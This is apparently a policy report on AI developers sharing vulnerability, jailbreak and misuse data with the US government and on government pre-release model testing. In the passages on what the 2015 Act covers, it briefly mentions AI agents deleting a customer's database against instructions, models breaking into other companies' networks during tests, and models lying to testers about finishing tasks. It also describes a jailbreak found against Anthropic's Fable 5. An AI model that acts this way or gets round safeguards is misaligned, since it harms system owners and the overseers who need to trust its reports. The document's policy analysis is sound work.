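Anthropic's ledger is the best public evidence of what happens to flaws after an AI model finds them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed the ledger since it opened in May 2026. By November 2, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning suspected flaws that nobody has necessarily checked. The ledger listed 7,349 of them. Garrity's count, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports it, divides them like this:

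| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Without the duplicates and withdrawn findings, 5,276 flaws remained, of which Anthropic had marked about 4% as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure". It adds that the number of fixed flaws had grown by only 15 since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates.

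The 4% figure makes the situation look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's count with a separate dashboard published by Anthropic. The dashboard showed that maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or about 12%. It counts a patch even if the maintainers have not replied to Anthropic's report, and many of those patches had evidently not changed a flaw's status in the ledger. The increase of 15 since September may therefore also be an undercount.

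Many of the reports were also recent. In early September the ledger listed 2,096 flaws as reported but not fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so more than half of November's 4,866 were added over the next two months. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches and may have sent some of those reports before listing them, but many maintainers probably had only a few weeks to respond. The figures also leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products with Anthropic's models and fix without announcing it.

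Even so, maintainers had not yet fixed about seven of every eight findings that Anthropic had reported. A shortage of people limits both the checking and the fixing of flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, about a sixth, and found 94% of them valid. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it does not have enough people to check the rest.

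In response, Anthropic launched a service called OSS Scanner on October 8. Open-source projects that sign up get free scans by Anthropic's strongest models, and their maintainers can check the results. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, and it warns on the dashboard that these may include false positives. This gets reports out faster, but it shifts the checking from Anthropic and the firms that work with it to volunteers.

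Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic and published 34 of them. According to VulnCheck, the project had rejected 19 of the 34 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, while nine awaited a decision. This is only one project, and many people have already examined its code, so other projects may find more real flaws. Still, the results cast some doubt on Lorenc's view in August that worries about validation were "probably a bit outdated". In late October, curl began requiring low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly, because so many reports were arriving from all sources.

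The models also tend to exaggerate how serious flaws are. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Such ratings give maintainers little help in deciding which reports to read first. Gold Eagle could do the most good by correcting the ratings before the reports go out, if it has enough analysts.

VulnCheck also argues that the flaws may be less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. Garrity found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of those flaws. But few attacks would also be expected if disclosure had worked, since defenders aim to fix flaws before attackers find them. The count also excludes the thousands of flaws that have no CVE entry yet.

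The duplicates may matter more. The ledger listed two in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity attributes the increase to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, though Claude could have reported some flaws twice. If Garrity is right about even half of the duplicates, other people found hundreds of the same flaws within months, and attackers could find them too.

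### When the government might want to keep a flaw secret

Most people who report a software flaw want it fixed, but intelligence agencies sometimes want to use it first. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying, military operations or law enforcement.

Flaws reported through CISA's disclosure program are exempt from this process, so a researcher who uses VINCE can expect CISA to treat the flaw as something to fix. Gold Eagle makes this less certain because one of its partners, the NSA, collects foreign intelligence. *When AI Finds a Software Flaw, Who Decides When the Affected Vendor Is Told* (Schlangen, 2026) points out that neither EO 14409 nor CISA's fact sheet explains who may delay a warning once a flaw reaches the clearinghouse.

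Suppose an AI developer reports a flaw in a common piece of network equipment to Gold Eagle, and an independent researcher reports the same flaw through VINCE later that day. The researcher's report is exempt from the equities process. If the developer's report is not, the government could be deciding whether to keep the flaw secret while CISA is already telling the manufacturer about it. The developer might also face an angry customer if attackers used the flaw during a delay it knew nothing about.

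Schlangen wants Congress to require Gold Eagle to record where each confirmed, nonpublic flaw came from and to notify the manufacturer immediately by default. An agency that wanted a delay would have to refer the flaw to the equities process. The government could still keep some flaws secret, but developers would know in advance how it would make that decision. No public evidence shows that Gold Eagle has held back a flaw. A clear rule would still matter, most of all to the developers it hopes to attract, because they cannot see what happens to a report after they send it.

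### Weaknesses in cryptography

Coordinated disclosure relies on someone being able to issue a patch. Often no one can do this for flaws in cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and prove that a software update is genuine. If an AI model finds a mistake in how one messaging app uses an encryption method, the app's maker can correct it. If the method itself is weak, thousands of products may need a new one, and some, such as the chips in bank cards, are hard to update. Anyone who has recorded messages encrypted with the weak method may also be able to read them later, even if the method has been replaced.

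Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

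On December 5 the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement announced no pause. Three days later the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down.

Restricting access to a finding is much like ordinary coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps quiet while others prepare a fix. A pause in research goes further, because it also prevents the companies from finding other weaknesses that defenders need to know about. A pause could still be worthwhile if the research risked leaking an attack on a widely used method, but outsiders can't judge that risk without knowing what the companies found.

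*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument is strongest if developers elsewhere are close behind, because a pause would then give Americans little extra time and leave them knowing less about which methods to replace. If rivals are years behind, secrecy could give banks and software makers time to switch to stronger methods, provided someone tells them to start.

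## What would have to change for AI developers to take part fully

AI developers can already share much under the 2015 Act, because it defines a cyber threat indicator by what the information describes, regardless of the technology it comes from. The Act is least suited to what developers know about their own models. Congress would have to legislate to close some of the gaps, but agency guidance or contracts between companies could close others.

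### What the Act's wording covers

In most cases, whether an AI developer's information counts as an indicator depends on how the U.S. Code defines two terms. A cybersecurity threat must be an action that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm a system or its data, and a security control is a measure that protects against such an effort. The information usually counts if people need it to describe a threat or a weakness in a control.

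No court appears to have applied these definitions to an AI model, and experts differ on how much they cover. Michael Daniel co-wrote the CNAS commentary that stresses companies' uncertainty, but seven months later he gave Roll Call a more hopeful view of the current wording. The two views are compatible, because a company's lawyer may think the Act probably covers a report and still refuse to send it.

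Attacks on the developer itself are easy to classify, because the address of a server that a thief used is an indicator whether the thief wanted bank records or model weights. Distillation by a rival developer is harder. The exclusion for breaking consumer terms of service may not apply, because a company that buys access in bulk usually signs a business agreement. But the developer would still have to show harm to a system or its data, which would be hard because the weights never leave its servers and it sold the answers that the rival collected.

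The nearest precedent concerns a different law, the main federal ban on hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license plate database in exchange for a bribe had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. A paying customer who queries a model for a forbidden purpose somewhat resembles that officer, but the resemblance is much weaker for a customer who hides behind a reseller to get around the developer's ban.

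AI developers would have to sort logs of misuse before sharing them under the Act. The Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a widespread attack from February 2026, in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. If the developer of one of those services found the attacker's account, it could rely on the Act to share the prompts about trying stolen passwords, because they describe a method of exploiting a vulnerability. The Act wouldn't cover any questions the attacker had asked about, say, a rental contract, so the developer couldn't rely on it to share the whole log.

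Other logs record misuse that falls entirely outside the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat. A scammer who has a chatbot write love letters to lonely people commits fraud without attacking a computer. Someone who asks how to grow a dangerous biological virus is not attacking a computer either.

The Act's list explicitly includes flaws that a model finds in other companies' software. It remains unclear whether sending those flaws to Gold Eagle would bring immunity from lawsuits, because immunity depends on using Homeland Security's system and the Treasury houses Gold Eagle. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the law firm Wiley Rein tells clients to check whether the Act protects both sending a flaw to Gold Eagle and applying any fix they receive in return.

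Whether a jailbreak is covered depends on what counts as a security control. A prompt might get a model to write a program for stealing passwords. The refusal it defeated was meant to protect other people's computers, and the definition covers measures that protect any information system. On that reading, the prompt is a method of defeating a security control, which is also on the list. A cautious lawyer could answer that Congress had firewalls and logins in mind, and that a trained habit of refusing is not a control. The first reading follows the text more closely, but nobody knows whether a judge would adopt it.

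A prompt that extracts instructions for a biological weapon probably falls outside the Act, because the safeguard it defeats protects people from disease rather than computers from attack. Many jailbreaks that work on biology requests also work on hacking requests. A developer could describe such a prompt by its effect on hacking requests and probably get protection, though this would be an indirect way to warn others about the biological risk.

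A dangerous-capability score more clearly falls outside the Act. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy practice network, the network's owner had agreed to the attack, so there was no unauthorized effort to describe. If the model had found a new flaw in real software while breaking in, OpenAI could have shared the flaw and the method of exploiting it under the Act. But the Act would not have protected OpenAI in sharing that the model succeeded every time.

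Reports of a model acting against instructions can fit the definition of a threat, which requires an action but does not require a human to take it. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database after the customer told it to change nothing, or leaves a test and enters another company's network, it harms a system or its data without permission. A report that a model lied to its testers about finishing a task usually would not fit, because the lie harms neither a system nor its data.

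| What the developer knows | Is it an indicator? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted theft of its model weights | Yes | None of substance |
| Distillation through resellers | Possibly | Whether it harms a system or its data |
| Log of a user hacking with its model | In part | How much of the log is "necessary" |
| Log of a user committing fraud or researching weapons | Usually no | Whether the user also attacked a computer |
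| Flaw its model found in other software | Yes | Whether Gold Eagle counts as the right route |
| Way past its model's safeguards against hacking | Probably | Whether a refusal is a "security control" |
| Way past its model's safeguards on biology | Probably not | Whether the same method also unlocks hacking |
| Dangerous-capability score | No | Methods and flaws found during the test may qualify |
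| Model breaking into or damaging a system against instructions | Probably | Whether a court would treat an AI system's conduct as an "unauthorized effort" |
| Model deceiving its testers | Probably not | Whether the deception damaged data |

OpenAI may still tell the government any score it likes, but without the Act's protections.

### The renewal bills

Andrew Garbarino's House bill, the *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act*, goes furthest toward covering AI. As introduced in September 2025, it would reword the definition of an indicator to include a security vulnerability affecting any technology on the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, "such as artificial intelligence". It would also confirm that companies may use AI security tools to monitor networks and remove personal details, which the existing Act never forbade.

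The change to the definition would do less than it appears to, because a "security vulnerability" would still have to be something that helps defeat or compromise a security control. If a judge decided that a model's refusals were not a security control, a jailbreak would fall outside the definition even if the definition named AI. The existing definition already covers more ordinary weaknesses in AI systems, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's files.

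Garbarino drafted another version a day later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). It would make the owners and operators of AI eligible for one-time classified briefings and add them to those who should get threat information quickly. The bill as introduced limited both to operators of critical infrastructure. AI is not a critical infrastructure sector, so many AI developers would have had to argue that they qualified. Negotiators could resolve this by adding two or three words to the bill.

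Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds have proposed a ten-year renewal of the Act that contains nothing about AI. Friedman (2025), in *Senate passes FY-26 defense policy bill without reauthorization of major info-sharing law*, reported that the Senate passed its defense bill in October 2025 without an amendment based on their proposal. Renewing the Act unchanged would give AI developers stable protection for whatever it already covers, but would not resolve any of the doubts listed in the table.

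The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* reports that the House put Garbarino's bill into the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 the following summer, while the Senate's draft had no matching provision. In May, a bipartisan group of House members had included a similar renewal in a wider AI proposal, which gained little support. An early print of the defense bill from the House Armed Services Committee also contained a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

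Another House bill addresses AI reporting without amending the 2015 Act. A June 2026 draft of H.R. 9333 from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in consultation with CISA, run a program for the voluntary reporting, collection and tracking of "artificial intelligence flaws". NIST would bring together companies, academics, civil society groups and agencies for this work. The program could give developers somewhere to send reports unrelated to hacking, but it would not by itself protect them for doing so.

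### Eight changes

GAO held a multi-day meeting with experts from government, industry and universities. Several of them named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key obstacles to defending computer systems with AI. GAO then listed 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information, but did not recommend any of them. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) adds that one option is long-term liability protection, and that experts saw uncertainty about liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. GAO did not mention that the existing protection was about to expire.

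Full participation by AI developers would take at least eight changes.

| Change | Who proposes it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider definitions | Garbarino; CNAS | Congress, though agency guidance would help |
| Protection for safety information unrelated to security | No renewal bill; members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange some by agreement | Congress for legal protection |
| Antitrust cover for rival developers | Schnabel and Crane | Congress for certainty; an agency statement for some comfort |
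| Privacy rules for user conversations | GAO lists AI privacy gaps in general | Agency guidance and developers' own terms |
| Secure handling of trade secrets | Garbarino, in part | Agency procedures and contracts; Congress for exchanges between companies |
| Cleared staff | Garbarino | Mostly agency action |
| A named agency with money | The AI Action Plan; Hersman; the House Science Committee | The president can name one; Congress has to fund it |
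| Intelligence flowing back to developers | Garbarino | Agency rules and practice |

#### Definitions and safety information

CNAS wants Congress to protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated attempts to extract a model's abilities. It also wants the Act to cover defensive techniques and procedures explicitly. These changes would help developers compare what each of them saw of the same campaign, but would do little to help them share information about jailbreaks. To protect that sharing, Congress would need to say that a security control includes a safeguard that stops a model from helping with an attack.

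The Congressional Research Service raises another option, wording general enough to cover technologies that do not exist yet. General wording would stay current longer than a list, but it would give lawyers less certainty when they decide whether to approve a report. Either option needs careful drafting because, as PolicyRisk's *§1501 Definitions* (2026) explains, the Act borrows its main cybersecurity terms from another section of the U.S. Code. Amending that section could change other programs that use the same terms.

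The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice already publish examples of what companies may share. Without waiting for Congress, they could add a jailbreak, an excerpt from a misuse log and an incident in which an AI agent entered the wrong network. The guidance would not bind judges, but company lawyers would at least know how the government interprets the Act.

Guidance could not extend the 2015 Act to cover a model's score on a biology test or a finding that a model deceives its testers. A developer that shares a score needs immunity less than a bank that shares a customer's emails, because a score contains no personal details and few people would have grounds to sue over its disclosure. The developer has more reason to worry that a rival will get the score through a public-records request, or that a regulator will use it in a case against the company. A new law could therefore focus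 on confidentiality and limits on government use, and be much narrower than the 2015 Act.

Protection would not make developers' test scores comparable. GAO notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in cyberattack or defense. If one developer reports that its model solved 80% of a private test and another reports 60% on a different test, an official learns very little about which model is more dangerous.

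#### Antitrust cover

The Act's antitrust exemption would cover two developers comparing accounts used by the same hacking group. It probably would not cover them telling each other what their unreleased models can do, which would reveal a good deal about future products. Agreeing to hold back those models until a safeguard is ready would be legally riskier, because agreements between competitors to delay products draw antitrust scrutiny.

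Schnabel and Crane want legislation for this reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue a statement like their 2014 one sooner than Congress could pass a law, but a customer or a smaller competitor could still sue. A developer that only wants to share a jailbreak could probably accept that risk, but one that wants to coordinate release dates should not.

#### User conversations and company secrets

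People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. The Act's rule on personal information works well for an email address in a phishing report, but deleting the name from a long conversation may not hide who wrote it. A user who mentions a small town, a rare disease and a job at the local school is easy to identify.

Better guidance could tell developers to share a description of the attacker's method first and hold back the conversation itself. They would send exact prompts only if recipients needed them to search their own records, and would leave out anything the user said about other matters. This would cover most useful cases, because other developers need to know, for example, that hackers are posing as security testers, but seldom need the chat itself.

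Garbarino's plan to let AI remove personal details makes sense given the volume of logs, but his drafts do not address what happens when the software misses something. If it misses a name that a human reviewer would have spotted, the company can say it didn't know the name was there. Guidance could require people to check a sample of the results, which would make that excuse harder to defend. Developers also have to keep their own privacy promises.

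Developers' secrets need protection from rivals as well as from thieves. A collection of jailbreaks shows where a developer's safeguards are weak, and a detailed capability test can show how far along its next model is. Garbarino would add copyright to the Act's trade secret clause, but that clause covers only what companies give the federal government, so developers that share with one another have to rely on contracts such as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

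Secure handling mostly depends on procedure. An agency could store model details apart from ordinary reports, record who opens them and delete them on a fixed date. It could also commit to these steps in the agreement a developer signs. A contract can specify who may read a file, which is the main concern for many trade secrets, though it can't stop a third party from suing.

#### Clearances and intelligence for developers

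If the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service planned to steal a model's weights through a particular contractor, the developer's security chief might not have the clearance to hear about it. The one-time briefings, or read-ins, that Garbarino proposes would let officials share the warning with selected people without clearing a whole department. His drafts rely on an existing clearance provision in homeland security law, so agencies could probably do much of this now. Read-ins suit an emergency, but a developer that expects to work with the NSA every week needs several people with lasting clearances and a secure place for them to read classified material.

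Information also has to reach the staff who can act on it. The Defense Department bars members of its exchange from using the exchange's indicators in their products, but it could make an exception for AI developers. Officials could protect their sources by supplying the indicator without explaining how they got it.

Developers would also benefit from plain answers from the government about what they report, such as whether suspicious accounts belonged to a known group or whether another company saw the same prompts. The government can't promise an answer every time, but a developer that sends many reports and hears nothing will probably assign fewer people to write them.

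#### An agency with a budget

Developers now deal with CISA on threats, the Treasury on Gold Eagle, CAISI on model tests and the NSA on foreign spies. States are adding their own programs, and California announced one for AI cyber defense in August 2026. Those who want a single lead disagree about which agency it should be. The administration chose Homeland Security for its planned AI center, the House Science Committee prefers NIST for AI flaws, and Hersman wants a new body.

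CAISI understands AI models best, but a company that reports an indicator directly to CAISI does not get immunity from lawsuits, because the report has not gone through Homeland Security's system. Garbarino's bill as introduced would make clear that companies may share with the agencies that oversee their sectors, but it would not change the immunity clause. Congress could add CAISI to that clause, or CISA could receive the reports and pass those about models to CAISI the same day. The second option needs no new law, but both agencies would need enough staff to read the reports.

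Funding is still unresolved. Garbarino's drafts require an outreach plan and yearly briefings to Congress but provide no money, and CISA is already short of staff. GAO includes stronger AI expertise among its workforce options. If the government named an agency for developers to contact but the agency lacked analysts, developers would know more clearly where to go but would get slower replies.

### Objections

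Civil liberties groups have worried since 2015 that companies would give the government too much information about their customers. CNAS argues that a decade of practice has done much to ease privacy concerns, and the clean inspector general reviews support that.

That record is reassuring, but companies mostly shared malicious addresses and file hashes, so it is weak evidence about chatbot conversations, which are far more revealing. Garbarino's drafts would also let agencies use shared information to quickly alert other agencies to threats against their systems, but would keep the uses in criminal cases that the Center for Democracy and Technology criticized. Congress could answer that objection by limiting agencies' use of conversation excerpts to cybersecurity and emergencies that threaten life. The government would have to give up some fraud cases, but developers could tell users exactly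 how agencies might use their conversations.

Others might object that the Act gives companies immunity but requires too little in return. A developer can accept the Act's protections, share one harmless address a year and withhold everything embarrassing. CNAS defends the arrangement by citing the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000. A financial industry group knew about the virus hours before the government did but did not alert the relevant agencies directly, and the virus went on to do billions of dollars in damage. But the example doesn't show that fear of lawsuits kept the group from alerting them.

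CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who predicted that expiry would cut threat information by perhaps "80 to 90 percent". Daniel saw no drop near that size during the lapses, though they were short.

The objection also overstates the immunity, which covers only the act of sharing. A customer whose data leaked can still sue over the break-in, and someone harmed by an unsafe model can still sue over the model. The limit on regulators is more questionable, because it restricts enforcement based on what a company shares. For AI safety information, Congress could let regulators act on the same facts if they learned them from another source. Congress could also ask companies for more in return for these protections. The Congressional Research Service mentions the option of requiring companies that collect a lot of threat information, such as cloud providers, to share it.

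Large developers would probably gain most from a wider Act, since they have lawyers, cleared staff and membership in the Frontier Model Forum. A startup that never sees the shared jailbreaks has to discover them itself, and its model may be less safe as a result. Garbarino's outreach plan covers small and rural infrastructure operators but doesn't mention small AI companies. Congress could grant antitrust protection only to groups that admit any developer meeting published security standards. Some developers would still be excluded, and should be, because a working jailbreak becomes more dangerous as more companies hold copies.

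Mission creep is the objection most likely to matter in the Senate. If "safety information" included any model output that somebody considers harmful, an agency could find itself discussing political speech with AI developers, which is similar to what Senator Rand Paul fears about CISA's dealings with social media companies. A law on AI safety would need the 2015 Act's exclusion for protected speech and a short list of the subjects it covers, such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and models that escape their operators' control.

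Even with those limits, Congress would do better to put safety information in a separate bill. One senator's amendment on speech has delayed renewal of the 2015 Act for more than a year, and banks and utilities should not have to wait through a second dispute over what chatbots may say. Clearer wording on AI vulnerabilities belongs in the renewal, because it stays within the Act's purpose. If Congress again extends the old text for a few months, Homeland Security and the Justice Department can still publish their AI examples.

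## Government access to AI models before release

Since 2024, AI developers have sometimes let government specialists test models before public release under agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. EO 14409, the June 2026 executive order that also created Gold Eagle, added a second arrangement in which the NSA has the main role. Both arrangements are voluntary. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models offline, and two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request.

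### How sharing a model differs from sharing threat data

The bank that reported a malicious server had already identified the threat, and other banks could block the address within minutes. Even the developer of an unreleased AI model doesn't know everything it can do. The government has to study the model after receiving it, and what it learns depends on its testers' skill, the tests they have ready and the time they get. Britain's AI Security Institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days only because it had already built the Zero Energy network.

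Leaking a model is also far worse than leaking an address, because anyone who steals the weights could run the model without safeguards. A developer can lower that risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers send it prompts, but the testers can't include classified information in those prompts. If the government runs a copy on its own classified systems, its prompts stay secret, but the developer has to trust the government with the weights.

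The 2015 Act offers developers little protection under either arrangement. A model is not a cyber threat indicator, so the Act's protections for trade secrets and its exemption from public-records laws don't cover it. The developer has to rely on its contract with the agency and on general law.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

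Developers "frequently" give government testers models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When a model with its usual safeguards refuses to write attack code, testers can't tell whether it could write the code for someone who got around those safeguards. Removing them lets testers measure that ability directly.

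The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The work focuses on national security. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. The reports covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development.

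By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not yet released. Its announcement named none of those models and gave no results. Secrecy makes sense before a launch, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether any test led a developer to strengthen a safeguard or postpone a release. The only effect NIST mentions is "voluntary product improvements".

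The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that CAISI has no authority to restrict a model, whatever its tests show. This leaves it with few options if a model does badly in testing and the developer still wants to launch it. The lack of authority also makes developers more willing to hand over a model without safeguards, because the testers can't use what they find to block it.

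### Section 3 of the executive order

Trump first planned to sign the order on May 21, with technology executives present. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House canceled the event after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before trusted partners got it, while the order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

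Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up the arrangement. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, but Commerce is not a lead agency.

Clause 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark to test what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

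There are good reasons to keep such tests secret. Foreign hackers could learn from published tests what the NSA finds hard, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy makes it hard for a developer to predict whether its next model will qualify. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so section 3 would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

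Under clause 3(b), the voluntary framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and permitted uses. The rules on permitted uses matter most for the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and would have a month's access to a model that could help it do so. The order leaves the framework to set out whether the agency may use the model in its own operations or only test it.

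Trusted partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For example, a software maker could search its own products for flaws before attackers have a similar model. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. The order does not specify who makes the final decision on a partner if the developer and the government disagree.

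Clause 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lennett notes that the May draft had the same language, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs.

Section 3(c) of the order limits only what section 3 authorizes. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws and prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. If an agency blocks a model under another statute, the developer can argue that the agency misread that statute, but it can't sue because the government broke the promise in 3(c).

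### One model's path to release

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to selected partners on March 1, 2027, and release it to the public on April 5. These dates are invented, but the steps before public release and the 30-day limit come from the order.

| Date | Step | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | The developer asks whether the model is a covered frontier model | How soon the government has to answer |
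| January 20 | The NSA's director designates the model | How the developer can contest the decision |
| January 30 | The government gets access, 30 days before the partners | What the NSA may use the model for |
| February | Government specialists test the model, and the two sides choose partners | Who decides if they disagree |
| March 1 | Partners start using the model to find flaws in their systems | How long this stage lasts |
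| April 5 | The developer releases the model to the public | What happens if the government objects |

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. In this example, the government therefore gets the model 65 days before the public does. Under the May draft, the government could have had it from December 1.

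Thirty days is enough for tests that are ready to run, as the British institute's four days on Zero Energy suggest, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem. If testers discover on February 25 that a simple prompt defeats the safeguards, the developer has to postpone the March launch or rush out a fix.

The process also starts late in a model's life. The developer's own staff may have been using this model since the previous autumn, and section 3 covers only what happens before a release. Several models broke into other companies' networks during tests in the summer of 2026. If this model had done the same in November, the government might not have learned of it through this channel until January.

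### The June 2026 export restrictions

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check each user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

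There is no doubt that the government issued this directive. Anthropic published its account the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote to the company to loosen the restrictions and then to lift them.

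The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's concerns reached senior officials. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any such technique. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

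The administration says Anthropic didn't take the warning seriously. An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate before turning to export controls. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic underestimated the problem or officials overreacted.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a license for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever been the legal basis for a worldwide rule covering every foreigner, including Canadians and British citizens.

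The department also treated a customer's remote use of a model as an export, although the customer never receives a copy. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers think it lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

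Members of Congress also questioned the directive. A June 18 letter called it a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said at a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions and that the law didn't require them to.

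On June 26, Lutnick loosened the controls with a letter that let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. The letter left Fable 5 restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

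Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council. Developers can already report malicious activity voluntarily under the 2015 Act, but Anthropic now had to do so under a private settlement. Other developers could not read the terms to see what the government might ask of them.

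Testing before the launch had not protected Anthropic. In the weeks before, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department, which issued the directive, also had a testing agreement with Anthropic through CAISI. A developer that let the government test its model might reasonably have expected at least a conversation before a shutdown, and officials say that conversation took place but failed within hours.

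If the jailbreak was a cyber threat indicator and Amazon had shared it under the 2015 Act, Anthropic could have argued that the Act's limit on regulatory use barred the department from acting on it. There is no public sign that Amazon shared it that way or that anyone has made this argument. But researchers and developers now know that reporting a jailbreak could take a product off the market, whether it is a rival's or their own.

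### OpenAI's limited launch

Before releasing GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were still under restrictions, OpenAI showed the government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it launched the models on June 26 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". The company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026).

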